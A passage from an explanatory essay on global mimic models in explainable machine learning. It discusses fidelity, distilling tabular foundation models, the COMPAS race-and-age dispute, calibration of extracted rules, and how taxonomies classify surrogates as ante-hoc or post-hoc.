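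A million queries also cover the possible inputs thinly. If each of 19 facts can be just "high" or "low", there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations, with about two artificial applicants for each. Many of those applicants would never exist, so much of the copy's size goes to regions that don't matter. Unceta and colleagues recognise that the input space gets harder to cover as the number of inputs grows. The paper doesn't report the copies' fidelity or the size of the trees. A tree that has to fit a million points exactly could be far too large to follow, in which case the bank would have replaced its black box with a less accurate one.

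### Choosing a mimic for a forest

For tree ensembles like the lender's, perfect fidelity is possible in principle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to convert any such ensemble into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input, and how to find the smallest such tree. Even the smallest may be enormous, since it has to reproduce the combined output of 500 trees exactly. Checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. The survey also points out that programs that find the best possible tree or rule list of a given size for labelled data can also find the best mimic, if the developer replaces the labels with the black box's outputs. The resulting mimic is guaranteed to have the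 highest fidelity on the sample that any model of the same type and size can have.

Quicker methods are more common. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve of them on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets. The black box is always a random forest, an ensemble of trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data. Nine of the methods learn from the forest's predictions. They range from a plain linear model to SLIM, which divides the cases with a few questions and fits a simple additive model to each group. The other three work from the forest's trees. One picks the tree most similar to all the others, another builds a new representative tree, and the third, inTrees, collects rules from the trees and keeps a short list of the best.

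No method did best by every criterion. SLIM was strongest overall at predicting numbers, and inTrees at predicting classes, which is the lender's task. But inTrees sets each rule's prediction from the actual outcomes of past cases, not from the forest's predictions, so the lender would get rules made from pieces of its ensemble with no guarantee that they reproduce the ensemble's decisions. A standard decision tree trained on the forest's predictions was among the useful alternatives for predicting classes, and it is closer to the idea of a mimic.

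In the classification simulations, the method that selects an existing tree from the forest came closest to using the same variables as the whole forest, but it was not the best at matching the forest's predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that prediction similarity alone is not enough to explain a forest.

### Students of tabular foundation models

Since 2025, some of the strongest black boxes for tables of data have been tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies a table of past cases with their outcomes and a new case, and the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training. It is slow because it has to process the whole table for each batch of predictions, and distillation is an obvious remedy. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a proprietary distillation tool from the developer of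 one such model. Given a dataset, the tool produces a small neural network or tree ensemble that performs nearly as well as the original model on that dataset.

In *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues distilled four foundation models into boosted trees and other students on 153 datasets. The best teacher had an average AUC of 0.908 and took 151 milliseconds per batch on a GPU. Its boosted-tree student had an average AUC of 0.882 and took 1.9 milliseconds on a CPU. CatBoost, a standard boosting program trained on the true labels, had 0.876, so the student kept only a small part of the teacher's advantage over it. On one dataset with 1,558 inputs, the teacher did slightly worse than CatBoost, and the student did worse than the teacher.

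Imitating these foundation models poses an unusual problem. If the case to be labelled is already in the table that the model uses for reference, the model looks up the answer. Tanna and colleagues found that it then assigns more than 99.9% probability to the true class, so the student learns nothing from the probabilities that the labels didn't already contain. They solved this by dividing the data into five parts and having the teacher label each part using only the other four. The lender faces a similar risk. A tree deep enough to memorise its training cases will repeat their outcomes, so a mimic trained on the ensemble's predictions for those cases learns mostly what happened to past borrowers. The ensemble's predictions for new applicants are better training data.

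In one of their experiments, on five small datasets with a neural network as the student, setting $\alpha$ to 0 gave an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for the usual mixture with $\alpha$ at 0.7. When $\alpha$ is 0, their formula uses only the true labels, and the teacher only influences how much weight each case gets. The result suggests that this student predicted better when it hardly imitated the teacher. The experiment doesn't compare the teacher's predicted classes with its probabilities, so it doesn't contradict the case for probabilities as it appears to. It also doesn't measure fidelity.

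None of these student models is meant to be read by a person. The boosted ensembles have up to 300 trees, with up to 64 leaves each. *TabPFN-2.5* suggests that its distilled models can suit systems with interpretability requirements. That may be true where a rule only allows certain types of model, but distilling a large tree ensemble from a foundation model doesn't make it easier for a person to follow.

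*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes TabDistill, a method that produces a readable model that isn't quite a mimic. TabDistill searches a foundation model's predictions for groups of two or three inputs that matter in combination. It then trains an explainable boosting machine on the true labels, with extra terms for the groups found most often. The foundation model influences the form of the readable model but not its targets, so there is no fidelity to measure. On 79 small datasets, the interactions TabDistill chose generally led to better predictions than those chosen by the boosting machine's standard method. The approach is well suited to a lender who wants an accurate model to read, but it is of little use for explaining decisions that a foundation model has already made.

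In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used rules to describe what such models do, and held those rules to a stricter standard than a single fidelity figure. A rule's probabilities had to correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy had to be within three percentage points of the model's, and its predicted classes had to agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. If an ensemble approves 90% of applicants, a mimic that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90% but a kappa of zero. Finally, the rule had to keep working when the researchers altered the model so that only the parts named in the rule remained.

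For one foundation model, TabPFNv2, the rule was a weighted vote among past cases, with weights that can be read off the network's ninth layer. This rule passed all four tests on 40 of 49 datasets. For another, TabICLv2, the rule assigns each new case to the class with the nearest average, and it passed all four on 43. Each rule fits in a sentence, but the weights and averages come from inside the network and have no individual meaning. An applicant could learn from such a rule that the model refused her because it treated her as similar to certain past borrowers, but not which of her income, debt, address or postcode made her similar.

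## What a mimic's fidelity shows about the black box

People read a global mimic to learn about a different model, and they usually reason like this:

1. The mimic gives the same outputs as the black box on nearly all test cases.
2. The mimic uses certain inputs in a certain way.
3. Therefore the black box uses those inputs in that way.

High fidelity doesn't show that a mimic uses the inputs in the same way as the black box, because two models can reach the same output for different reasons. The inference would be valid only if every model that matched the black box this closely had to use the inputs in the same way, and that is false whenever one input can substitute for another.

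If a mimic matched the lender's ensemble on every possible application, including combinations of details that no real applicant has, the two would be the same mathematical function. Changing the postcode would then have the same effect on both, even if the ensemble consisted of 500 trees and the mimic was a single huge tree. But a test sample covers only a small part of the possible inputs, usually the part where applicants' details combine in ordinary ways.

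### Income or postcode

Suppose a lender uses a simpler black box that approves applicants with incomes above 30,000 and refuses all others. An outsider who doesn't know the applicants' incomes trains a mimic on the decisions, and the mimic learns to approve applicants from the north of the city and refuse those from the south. Richer people mostly live in the north, so the two rules usually give the same decision. The last two columns count 1,000 applicants before and after a change in housing patterns.

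| Applicants | Black box | Mimic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, income above 30,000 | approve | approve | 570 | 420 |
| South, income of 30,000 or less | refuse | refuse | 380 | 280 |
| South, income above 30,000 | approve | refuse | 30 | 180 |
| North, income of 30,000 or less | refuse | approve | 20 | 120 |

Before the change, the two models' verdicts match for 950 applicants, so fidelity is 95%. Afterwards they match for 700, so fidelity is 70%. Fidelity fell only because people moved. Neither model changed, and 600 applicants have incomes above 30,000 in both columns.

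The mimic's account of the reasons was already wrong when fidelity was 95%. If nobody had moved, fidelity would have stayed at 95% and the account would still have been wrong. So an explanation can be wrong even when fidelity holds steady, though a fall in fidelity can reveal the error.

A direct test would have exposed the mistake on the first day. If a southern applicant with an income of 35,000 resubmitted her application with only the postcode changed to a northern one, the mimic's decision would change but the black box's would not. Tan and colleagues ran this kind of test on their FICO network. It requires permission to query the black box.

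The mistake matters because refusing people for living in the south may be unlawful discrimination, and this lender isn't doing that. If instead the black box used postcode and the mimic used income, the mimic would make a discriminatory policy look like an ordinary one.

An analyst with the income data would probably have avoided the error, since a mimic that splits on income matches this black box perfectly. The risk is greatest when the mimic lacks an input that the black box uses, which is nearly always the case when outsiders investigate a secret model.

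### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica was in that position in 2016, when it examined the COMPAS re-arrest score. It obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, but not the formula or most of the questionnaire answers behind them. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether COMPAS gave each one a low score or a higher one (medium or high). Because its target is the score and not the re-arrest, the regression is in effect a global mimic. Its main terms are

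$$\begin{aligned}\text{log-odds of a higher score} = {} & -1.526 + 0.477\,[\text{black}] + 1.308\,[\text{under 25}] - 1.356\,[\text{over 45}] \\ & + 0.269 \times \text{prior offences} + 0.686\,[\text{reoffended}] + \dots\end{aligned}$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups and whether the charge was a misdemeanour. One input, whether the defendant reoffended within two years, is something COMPAS couldn't have known when it produced the score.

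ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other inputs. This figure comes from comparing two men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence. The regression formula gives the white man a 17.9% chance of a higher score and the black man a 25.9% chance, which is 45% more. The percentage varies with the profile, and if both men are under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, which is 27% more for the black man. A similar regression for COMPAS's separate violence score put the increase at 77%. In its news story, ProPublica wrote that its test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offending, age and gender.

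Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated the regression on a slightly different version of the data and also got a large coefficient for race, but they disputed what it meant. They objected generally, as Rudin had earlier, that race correlates with age and criminal history. More specifically, they argued that ProPublica had adjusted for age badly.

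ProPublica sorted ages into three bands, so its analysis treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as equivalent in age. Rudin and her co-authors found a way to estimate how COMPAS itself uses age. According to the company's documentation, only current age and age at first arrest can lower the score. Among people of the same age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to those whose first arrest was recent and whose scores are not raised by any other input. If such people exist at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

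The documentation gives a formula in which that edge would be a straight line, but in the data it bends. The underlying score, before COMPAS converts it to a scale of 1 to 10, falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. By this estimate, age alone lowers the score by about 0.8 between 26 and 44, ages that fall within one of ProPublica's bands. The median black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant was 33, so a regression that includes only the age band can attribute the effect of age differences within it to race.

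The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. The table gives the models' typical errors (root mean square error) for the general score.

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
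| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

For every mimic that used race, the researchers had another that did almost as well without it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This is a fair reading, but their claim that adding race does not improve accuracy is a little too strong. Adding race reduced the error by 2% to 3% in all four comparisons, and in all four for the violence score.

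None of these models explained the rest of the score well, possibly because of missing data. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. The form includes a question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which they call a proxy for socioeconomic status. The documented formula has no term for race, so what matters is how much COMPAS relies on proxies like this, most of which nobody outside the company could measure. The missing data also undermine other mimics of COMPAS. If age correlates with the missing answers, an additive model's curve for age will absorb part of their effect.

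Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, replied through its researchers Jackson and Mendoza. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Northpointe called the formula in its guide an informal description for practitioners, and said that explaining how it transforms variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and her colleagues take this as a sign that their curve for age may be right. Northpointe also objected that their "without age" models still included age at first arrest. They answer that they looked for an effect of that input and found none.

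A third objection was more damaging. COMPAS counts arrests, but the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. Their first article had called the link between the score and criminal history weak, but a clearer link began to appear when they recounted. Their reconstruction of COMPAS is therefore vulnerable to the same problem they found in ProPublica's, since its conclusions depend on which inputs they had and how they measured them. They had said from the outset that nobody could verify their hypotheses without the formula.

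They also challenge ProPublica's other finding, that COMPAS wrongly rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. They tested a rule that predicts re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. The rule doesn't use race, yet its false alarm rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants, because they were younger on average. So a gap in error rates doesn't show that a model uses race either. But the gap in COMPAS's errors is still real, and about twice as large as the age rule's.

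Chouldechova's *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020) responded to the first article's wider case for transparent models. Rudin and colleagues report her argument that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box, and that other kinds of transparency may be more useful for judging fairness. She cites investigations in which very simple statistics revealed unfair results. She is right about outcomes, and ProPublica's comparison of error rates is such a statistic, but this doesn't make the regression evidence of how COMPAS works.

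Several mimics fit COMPAS about equally well but imply different explanations of how it works, so ProPublica's regression doesn't establish that COMPAS uses race, nor do the models without race establish that it avoids proxies for race. To determine which explanation is right, researchers would need the formula or permission to submit altered questionnaires.

### Rival mimics, new cases and small groups

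The COMPAS models differed in whether they included race, but mimics can also differ when they have the same inputs. Decision trees are especially prone to this because everything below the first question depends on it. Suppose the lender is building a tree to mimic its ensemble, and a first question about income alone would match the ensemble's verdict for 80% of applicants, while one about debt would match it for 79%. For 11% of applicants only the income question matches the ensemble, and for 10% only the debt question does. In a random sample of 1,000 applicants, debt will come out ahead about one time in four. The lender would then get a tree that starts with debt and has different questions underneath, perhaps with almost the same fidelity. An analyst who sees only this tree may report that the ensemble uses debt first.

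A mimic with low fidelity leaves even more room for rival accounts of the black box. Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019), in *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, fitted small trees to a random forest trained on the records of 23,095 patients. They measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the forest's outputs that a tree reproduces. It was about 0.3 for a tree of depth three and 0.4 for one of depth four. Both trees give simple rules about age and blood pressure, but they miss most of the variation in the forest's outputs. The paper says that the trees approximate the forest poorly, and that nobody knows how high $R^2$ should be before people trust a mimic.

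*Annexe 3*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends $R^2$ as a measure of how well a mimic approximates its black box. But $R^2$ compares only outputs, so a high value wouldn't have revealed the postcode error. And because several mimics can fit about equally well, someone can choose one that looks fairer than the black box is.

Fidelity also tends to be lower on cases the mimic hasn't seen. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, trained neural networks on 25 public datasets and fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions. Fidelity estimated from the training cases in the trees' leaves averaged about 94%, but on new cases the trees matched the networks 88% of the time. The worst result was for a dataset of sonar signals, where the estimated fidelity was 91% and the actual fidelity was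 72%.

These new cases came from the same datasets as the old ones, so this is the mildest version of the problem. When the population changes, as in the housing example, the original test puts no limit on how far fidelity can fall. The same is true of a mimic trained and tested on artificial applicants if real applicants differ from them.

Average fidelity can hide a weak leaf, as it did in the lender's depth-three tree, and a short formula gives the worst case for any group. If overall fidelity is $f$ and a group makes up a share $p$ of the cases, then fidelity within the group can be as low as

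$$1 - \frac{1 - f}{p}$$

or zero, if this is negative. With a fidelity of 95%, a tenth of the applicants could have a mimic that is right about the ensemble's verdict only half the time. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the mimic could be wrong about every single verdict. These are worst cases, but an overall figure can't rule them out, so a regulator who cares about a minority should ask for the fidelity within that minority.

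A tree's fidelity can vary widely between its leaves. Johansson and colleagues trained a network on 12,665 molecules to predict whether each blocks an enzyme that helps the body process drugs, then extracted a tree from the network. In one leaf, for molecules with a low value of a measure called LogP, the tree matched the network an estimated 96% to 100% of the time. In another, the estimate was 45% to 66%, so the researchers labelled that leaf "indecisive". A chemist could use the first leaf's rule to summarise the network's behaviour but should ignore the second leaf's rule.

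### What the remedies establish

Instability is fairly simple to remedy, because a developer can query the black box as often as she likes. In the example with income and debt, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cases reduces the chance of picking the wrong first question from about 25% to 1.5%. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) uses a statistical test before each split to check whether the leading question would probably be chosen again with a fresh sample. If not, the program generates more cases.

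Passing such a test shows that the tree isn't an accident of sampling, but not that the black box works like the tree. The outsider without income data would get the postcode rule every time, however many verdicts she collected.

Calibration addresses uneven fidelity. It aims to make a tree's estimates of its own fidelity accurate, so that among cases where the tree estimates 90%, it matches the black box 90% of the time. Johansson and his co-authors held back a third of the training examples, used the rest to train the network and extract the tree, and recorded how often the two agreed on the examples held back. They converted these records into estimates with Venn-Abers prediction, which gives a range instead of a single number.

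The range comes from trying both possible answers for a new case. Suppose 50 of the held-back applicants reach the same leaf as a new applicant, and the black box approves 45 of them. Adding the new applicant makes the share of approvals 45 out of 51 (88.2%) if the black box refuses her, or 46 out of 51 (90.2%) if it approves her. The leaf's estimate is the range between these two shares. With only ten held-back applicants in the leaf, nine of them approved, the range would be wider, from 81.8% to 90.9%, because there is less evidence. The full method also pools leaves where necessary so that a higher score from the tree never leads to a lower estimate.

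On the 25 datasets, uncalibrated trees overestimated their fidelity by six percentage points on average, and calibrated trees underestimated it by less than one. A standard measure of calibration error fell from 0.064 to 0.018, and it improved on 23 of the datasets. Average fidelity hardly changed (88.3% without calibration and 88.2% with it), so the calibrated trees copied the black box no better, but readers could see where not to rely on them.

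Calibration only gives users an accurate warning about low fidelity in extracted rules, although the paper claims that it solves the problem. In the housing example, calibration would correctly estimate that the postcode rule matches the black box for about 97% of northern applicants and 93% of southern ones, but the rule would still give the wrong reason. The estimates are also reliable only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. After people moved, the true figures would be 78% and 61%, and the lender would have to calibrate again to find this out.

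A more radical remedy is to require that the explanation match the network exactly. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, argue that a simplified mimic always differs from the way a deep network works. Their alternative, OpenBox, applies to networks whose units each switch between a few linear functions. Once it is fixed which function each unit uses, the whole network reduces to a linear model. OpenBox calculates that model from the network's weights, along with the region of inputs to which it applies. Together, the linear models are mathematically equivalent to the network, so what they show about an input's effect is also true of the network.

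A network with only 20 two-way switches has up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, patterns, each with its own linear model, though many patterns may never occur. An applicant can look up the linear model for her own region, but the entire collection is too long for anyone to read as a description of the lender's policy.

Whether a network can have a description that is both short and accurate depends on the network. Boix-Adserà (2024) studies this question in *Towards a Theory of Model Distillation*. He asks when a program that can inspect a trained model $f$ and draw random inputs can find a model $g$ of a simpler kind such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

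$$\Pr[\,g(\mathbf{x}) \neq f(\mathbf{x})\,] \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the program must reach at least 95% fidelity in at least 99% of runs. Boix-Adserà proves that extracting a simple model to this standard can take far less computation than learning it from labelled data. For example, he shows that a program can efficiently extract a decision tree from a network that behaves like one, provided that a weighted sum of the network's internal values can recover each intermediate step of the tree, such as "income is high and debt is low".

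The guarantee assumes that the network meets that condition, which a developer would need to check. It also covers only outputs, on inputs like those the program drew. Because the method looks inside the network, it provides better evidence about the reasons for a verdict than comparing verdicts could. But a value can be recoverable from a network without affecting its output. To show that the network uses "income is high and debt is low", a researcher would still have to alter the part of the network that represents it and see whether the verdict changes.

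## Where the global mimic belongs

A readable tree that the lender trains on its ensemble's predictions fits both the ante-hoc and post-hoc categories. Some authors therefore class such trees as post-hoc, some class them as interpretable models, and some put them in a separate category.

"Global mimic" is not an established category name in the main surveys. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged the vocabularies of more than 50 earlier surveys. They call the readable copy a surrogate or proxy model, and they call the process of training one "model distillation", "student-teacher approach" or "model induction".

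### Post-hoc, because the black box comes first

Burkart and Huber class every surrogate as post-hoc. Their argument has three premises:

1. Interpretability is ante-hoc if it is there from the beginning of the model's creation, and post-hoc if it comes afterwards.
2. A developer can fit a surrogate only to a black box that already exists.
3. The black box goes on making the predictions, and the surrogate makes it interpretable.

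They conclude that learning an interpretable model and fitting a surrogate are mutually exclusive, since one is ante-hoc and the other post-hoc.

The conclusion follows if "the model" in premise 1 means the black box. That reading relies on premise 3, which isn't always true. Burkart and Huber themselves mention approaches that completely replace a model with an understandable one, such as a decision tree. If the lender replaces its ensemble with the small tree, then "the model" is the tree, which was readable from the moment it was created.

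They also classify surrogates by more than timing. They divide the field by what the developer is doing: learning interpretable models, fitting surrogates or generating explanations. They use only two labels for timing, ante-hoc and post-hoc, and their summary diagram shows global surrogates on a separate route from both.

Schwalbe and Finzel reach the same conclusion by slightly different reasoning. They call a method post-hoc if it finds an interpretable helper model without changing the trained model. The helper can mimic the trained model's full behaviour or approximate only one aspect of it, such as how much each input matters. They find the two hard to tell apart in practice and call every helper a surrogate. Yet when they list intrinsically interpretable models, their example of an additive model is the Additive Model Explainer, which trains an additive surrogate for a neural network.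 That makes sense if the list classifies models by form, but it means a surrogate can appear under both post-hoc methods and intrinsically interpretable models.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses a stricter premise, that ante-hoc methods avoid a black box in the first place. By that standard, no mimic is ante-hoc, even one that has replaced its black box. Suppose one developer trains a tree on repayment records, another trains a tree on the ensemble's predictions, and by chance the two trees are identical. Whichever tree the lender deploys, every applicant gets the same decision for the same reason. Yet under the strict premise, only the first tree is ante-hoc. The difference in history may matter to someone investigating the source of the tree's mistakes, but not to someone reading the tree to understand its decisions.

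### Interpretable, because the result is a readable model

Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, by contrast, put mimics on the ante-hoc side, discussing them in their section on intrinsically interpretable models. They say that developers can construct a globally interpretable model either by training it on data under constraints such as sparsity or by extracting it from a complex model, which they call "interpretable model extraction" or "mimic learning".

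They argue that a decision tree or other readable model that approximates a complex model closely enough will reflect the complex model's statistical properties. The developer then has a model that predicts about as well and is much easier to understand. The argument is plausible for properties such as the share of applicants approved, but it doesn't extend to the reasons for approval, since the mimic can use postcode where the complex model uses income.

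Du and colleagues' introduction seems to contradict this placement. It defines post-hoc interpretability as creating a second model to explain an existing one, which is what most people use a mimic for. The two passages are compatible if the mimics in the later section are meant to replace the original model. Du and colleagues do write of converting the original model into a decision tree, and comparable predictions are a benefit only if someone uses the tree to predict.

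Du and colleagues also describe a trade-off that depends on how people use the mimic. Intrinsically interpretable models give undistorted explanations but may predict less accurately, while post-hoc methods keep the original model's accuracy but give only approximate explanations. By this test, the lender's small tree is intrinsically interpretable if the lender deploys it, but post-hoc if the lender keeps the ensemble and uses the tree to explain it.

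### A separate heading

DARPA, the American military's research agency, gave black-box imitation its own category. In August 2016, David Gunning presented the agency's plans for a research programme on slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The slides listed three strategies, which Gunning and Aha (2019) later described in more detail in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. "Deep explanation" means changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features or generate explanations. "Interpretable models" covers techniques that learn more structured or causal models, such as Bayesian rule lists. "Model induction" means experimenting with any model as a black box to infer an approximate explainable model.

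DARPA used the categories to organise a portfolio of research projects, and the 2016 slides already divided the future teams into deep learning, interpretable model and model induction teams. That plan did not require DARPA to decide whether a mimic is ante-hoc or post-hoc.

Model induction only partly overlaps with the idea of a global mimic. It includes local methods, such as Gunning and Aha's example, LIME, a system by Ribeiro and his co-authors that fits a new line for every applicant. It also leaves out some programs that copy a whole network, because they don't treat the network as a black box. DeepRED, for example, converts each layer into rules, then merges and simplifies them.

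*Explainability II*, a guide from the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, RBC Borealis, lists DeepRED as a proxy model. The guide discusses proxy models under their own heading, between global post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models, but the caption to its overview diagram treats distilling an existing model into a simpler one as a post-hoc method. The caption also distinguishes between using the simpler model only to explain the original and replacing the original with it, which the other classifications mostly leave implicit. In the first case, the explanations are unreliable to the extent that the two models' results differ. In the second, performance may suffer.

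### Four criteria and the lender's four choices

These authors classify mimics differently partly because they consider different facts. Four such facts are when the developer makes the readable model, what the developer trains it on, whether its explanation of the deployed model is exact or approximate, and whether the black box stays in use. The table compares the lender's four options on these facts.

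| The lender's choice | When it makes a readable model | What it trains that model on | Explanation of the deployed model | Ensemble in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a tree on repayment data | Before deployment, without a black box | Repayment records | Exact | No |
| Explain the ensemble case by case | After the ensemble, if at all | The ensemble's scores near the case, if anything | Depends on the method | Yes |
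| Keep the ensemble and read a mimic | After the ensemble | The ensemble's outputs | Approximate | Yes |
| Deploy the mimic | After the ensemble | The ensemble's outputs | Exact | No |

The entries for case-by-case explanation vary because LIME fits a small model and a counterfactual search does not. LIME's line approximates the ensemble, while a counterfactual that the lender has checked is exact for it. "Exact" in the table is conditional on the tree being short enough to follow and its inputs meaning something to the reader. A mimic that provably matches the ensemble on every input would be an exception to "approximate".

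Keeping the ensemble and deploying the mimic involve the same training procedure. The difference is in what the tree's explanation is true of.

Suppose the tree matches the ensemble's decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants. If the ensemble makes the decisions, the tree can't explain the other 50, because it would have decided the opposite. If the tree makes the decisions, all 1,000 applicants can learn the rule behind their decision, but 50 of them get a different decision from the one the ensemble would have made.

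Deploying the tree differs from using it to explain the ensemble, even in the 950 cases where their verdicts match. Suppose both refuse an applicant, and the tree does so because the applicant's debt exceeds half their income. If the tree is deployed, that is the reason for the refusal. If the ensemble is deployed, that reason is a guess about how its 500 trees voted, and it could be wrong even though the verdicts match.

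The lender could switch from one arrangement to the other without retraining anything. The tree's creation date and training data would stay the same, but its rules would become the deployed model instead of an approximation of it. So neither fact determines whether the lender's explanations are exact.

This suggests treating "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" as descriptions of how an explanation relates to a particular model. The tree's rules are an ante-hoc explanation of the tree's predictions and a post-hoc explanation of the ensemble's. Burkart and Huber are right when the tree is used to explain the ensemble, and Du and colleagues are right when it is used to make predictions. Their views conflict only if a mimic must have the same label for both uses.

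Neither label indicates what the developer trained the tree on. This can matter because a deployed mimic may have learned some of the ensemble's mistakes, so an auditor who finds that it treats a group of applicants badly may need to examine the retired ensemble as well as the repayment records. That is a good reason to have a separate name for mimics, but the name would describe how a model was trained, as "trained on repayment data" does, and would not by itself indicate how far anyone can rely on the explanation.

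### The source of the explanatory information

Sokol and Vogt instead propose classifying explanations by where their information comes from. They call information endogenous if it comes directly from the model that makes the prediction and uses the same inputs, and exogenous if it comes from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or uses a different representation of the data. They hold that the division between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods stems from the source of the information and how the model supplies it, not from the procedure that generates the explanation.

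The test classifies the lender's two uses of a mimic differently. The tree's rules are exogenous while the ensemble makes the decisions, because the tree is then a separate model, and they become endogenous once the tree makes the decisions itself. Short rules that an algorithm extracts from a very large deployed tree are also endogenous, so Sokol and Vogt count them as guaranteed to be truthful.

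They also grade explanations by translucency, which is how much an explanation draws on the model's inner structure. Reading a tree's questions or a linear model's weights has high translucency, while changing an input and watching the output has low translucency. They describe the demanding form of ante-hoc interpretability as endogenous information with high translucency, and say post-hoc methods generally have low translucency or use exogenous information.

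Exogenous information can still be accurate. A single tree that provably matches the ensemble on every application is a separate model, so its rules are exogenous, but they correctly show the effect of debt in the ensemble. The source of the information therefore indicates whether an explanation needs outside evidence of its accuracy. A deployed tree needs none, while a mimic needs either a proof of equivalence or tests against the black box.

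### "In-hoc" as a middle category

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, also puts a category between ante-hoc and post-hoc, called in-hoc, but it doesn't contain mimics. Intrinsic (ante-hoc) models define the path to a decision as part of the model. Post-hoc explainers such as LIME work on top of a black box after it has made a decision. In-hoc methods, such as the saliency method GradCAM, interpret the model's weights while it makes a prediction, or change its training so that it provides additional information.

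GradCAM explains an already trained network, so it is post-hoc if the dividing line is training. Swamy classifies it as in-hoc because it uses the network's internals at the time of the prediction. But a developer can train a mimic using only the black box's outputs, months before or after any given prediction.

Definitions based on the time of a decision can also make the same mimic both ante-hoc and post-hoc. *In Terms of Explainability* calls an explanation ante-hoc if it comes before the event it explains. Suppose the lender publishes its mimic's rules in March, and the ensemble refuses an applicant in June, apparently for the published reason. The rules came before the refusal, so they are an ante-hoc explanation of it. They came after the ensemble's training, so they are a post-hoc explanation of the ensemble, though their accuracy is the same whichever event the lender picks.

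### Black boxes trained to be easy to mimic

Some methods prepare a black box for its mimic. Burkart and Huber mention approaches that steer a model towards a more explainable state as it learns. In one version, tree regularisation, a developer trains a neural network to minimise

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{average number of questions per case in a tree that mimics the network}$$

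At intervals during training, a program fits a decision tree to the network's current outputs and counts how many questions a typical case passes through. Training requires a penalty that changes smoothly, but this count jumps whenever the tree changes shape. The program therefore trains a small second network to estimate the count from the main network's weights, and uses the estimate as the penalty.

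Suppose a lender needs a tree that asks twelve questions per applicant to match an ordinary network's decisions for 95% of applicants. Training with a large enough $\lambda$ might produce a network that a tree asking only four can match equally well. The lender would still use the network to make decisions, while using the smaller tree to explain them.

By the timing criterion, this method is partly ante-hoc and partly post-hoc. The developer applies the penalty during training, so the effort to make the network explainable is ante-hoc. The final tree comes from the trained network's outputs, so the explanation is post-hoc. It is also still approximate, because the penalty makes the mimic short but doesn't force it to agree with the network. The explanation can therefore be wrong about the deployed model, even though explainability was part of the design from the start.

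The method also lacks the unobtrusiveness that people often value in post-hoc methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, the 2025 survey, describes the key idea of post-hoc explainability as explaining a model's behaviour unobtrusively. The penalty changes which network the lender ends up with, and so may change who gets a loan. Swamy's "in-hoc" suits the training step better, since her term includes changes to a model's training, but it doesn't describe the approximate tree that results.

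### Concept bottlenecks made from a trained network

A concept bottleneck usually has its concepts from the start, but developers can also add them to a trained network. A post-hoc concept bottleneck uses the network's internal representation of an image to score concepts such as wing colour, and a simple classifier then predicts the species from the scores. This classifier replaces the last part of the network, while the earlier layers stay in use. It usually learns from the true labels, so it isn't a mimic even though a black box came first.

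Schwalbe and Finzel discuss a similar design, the semantic bottleneck network. Its developers insert a layer of concepts into a trained network, train the connections that lead to this layer and then train the part that follows. Schwalbe and Finzel call this a post-hoc approach but discuss it under self-explaining models, which they treat as an alternative to post-hoc methods. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the concepts are added after the network was first trained but become part of the model that makes the predictions.

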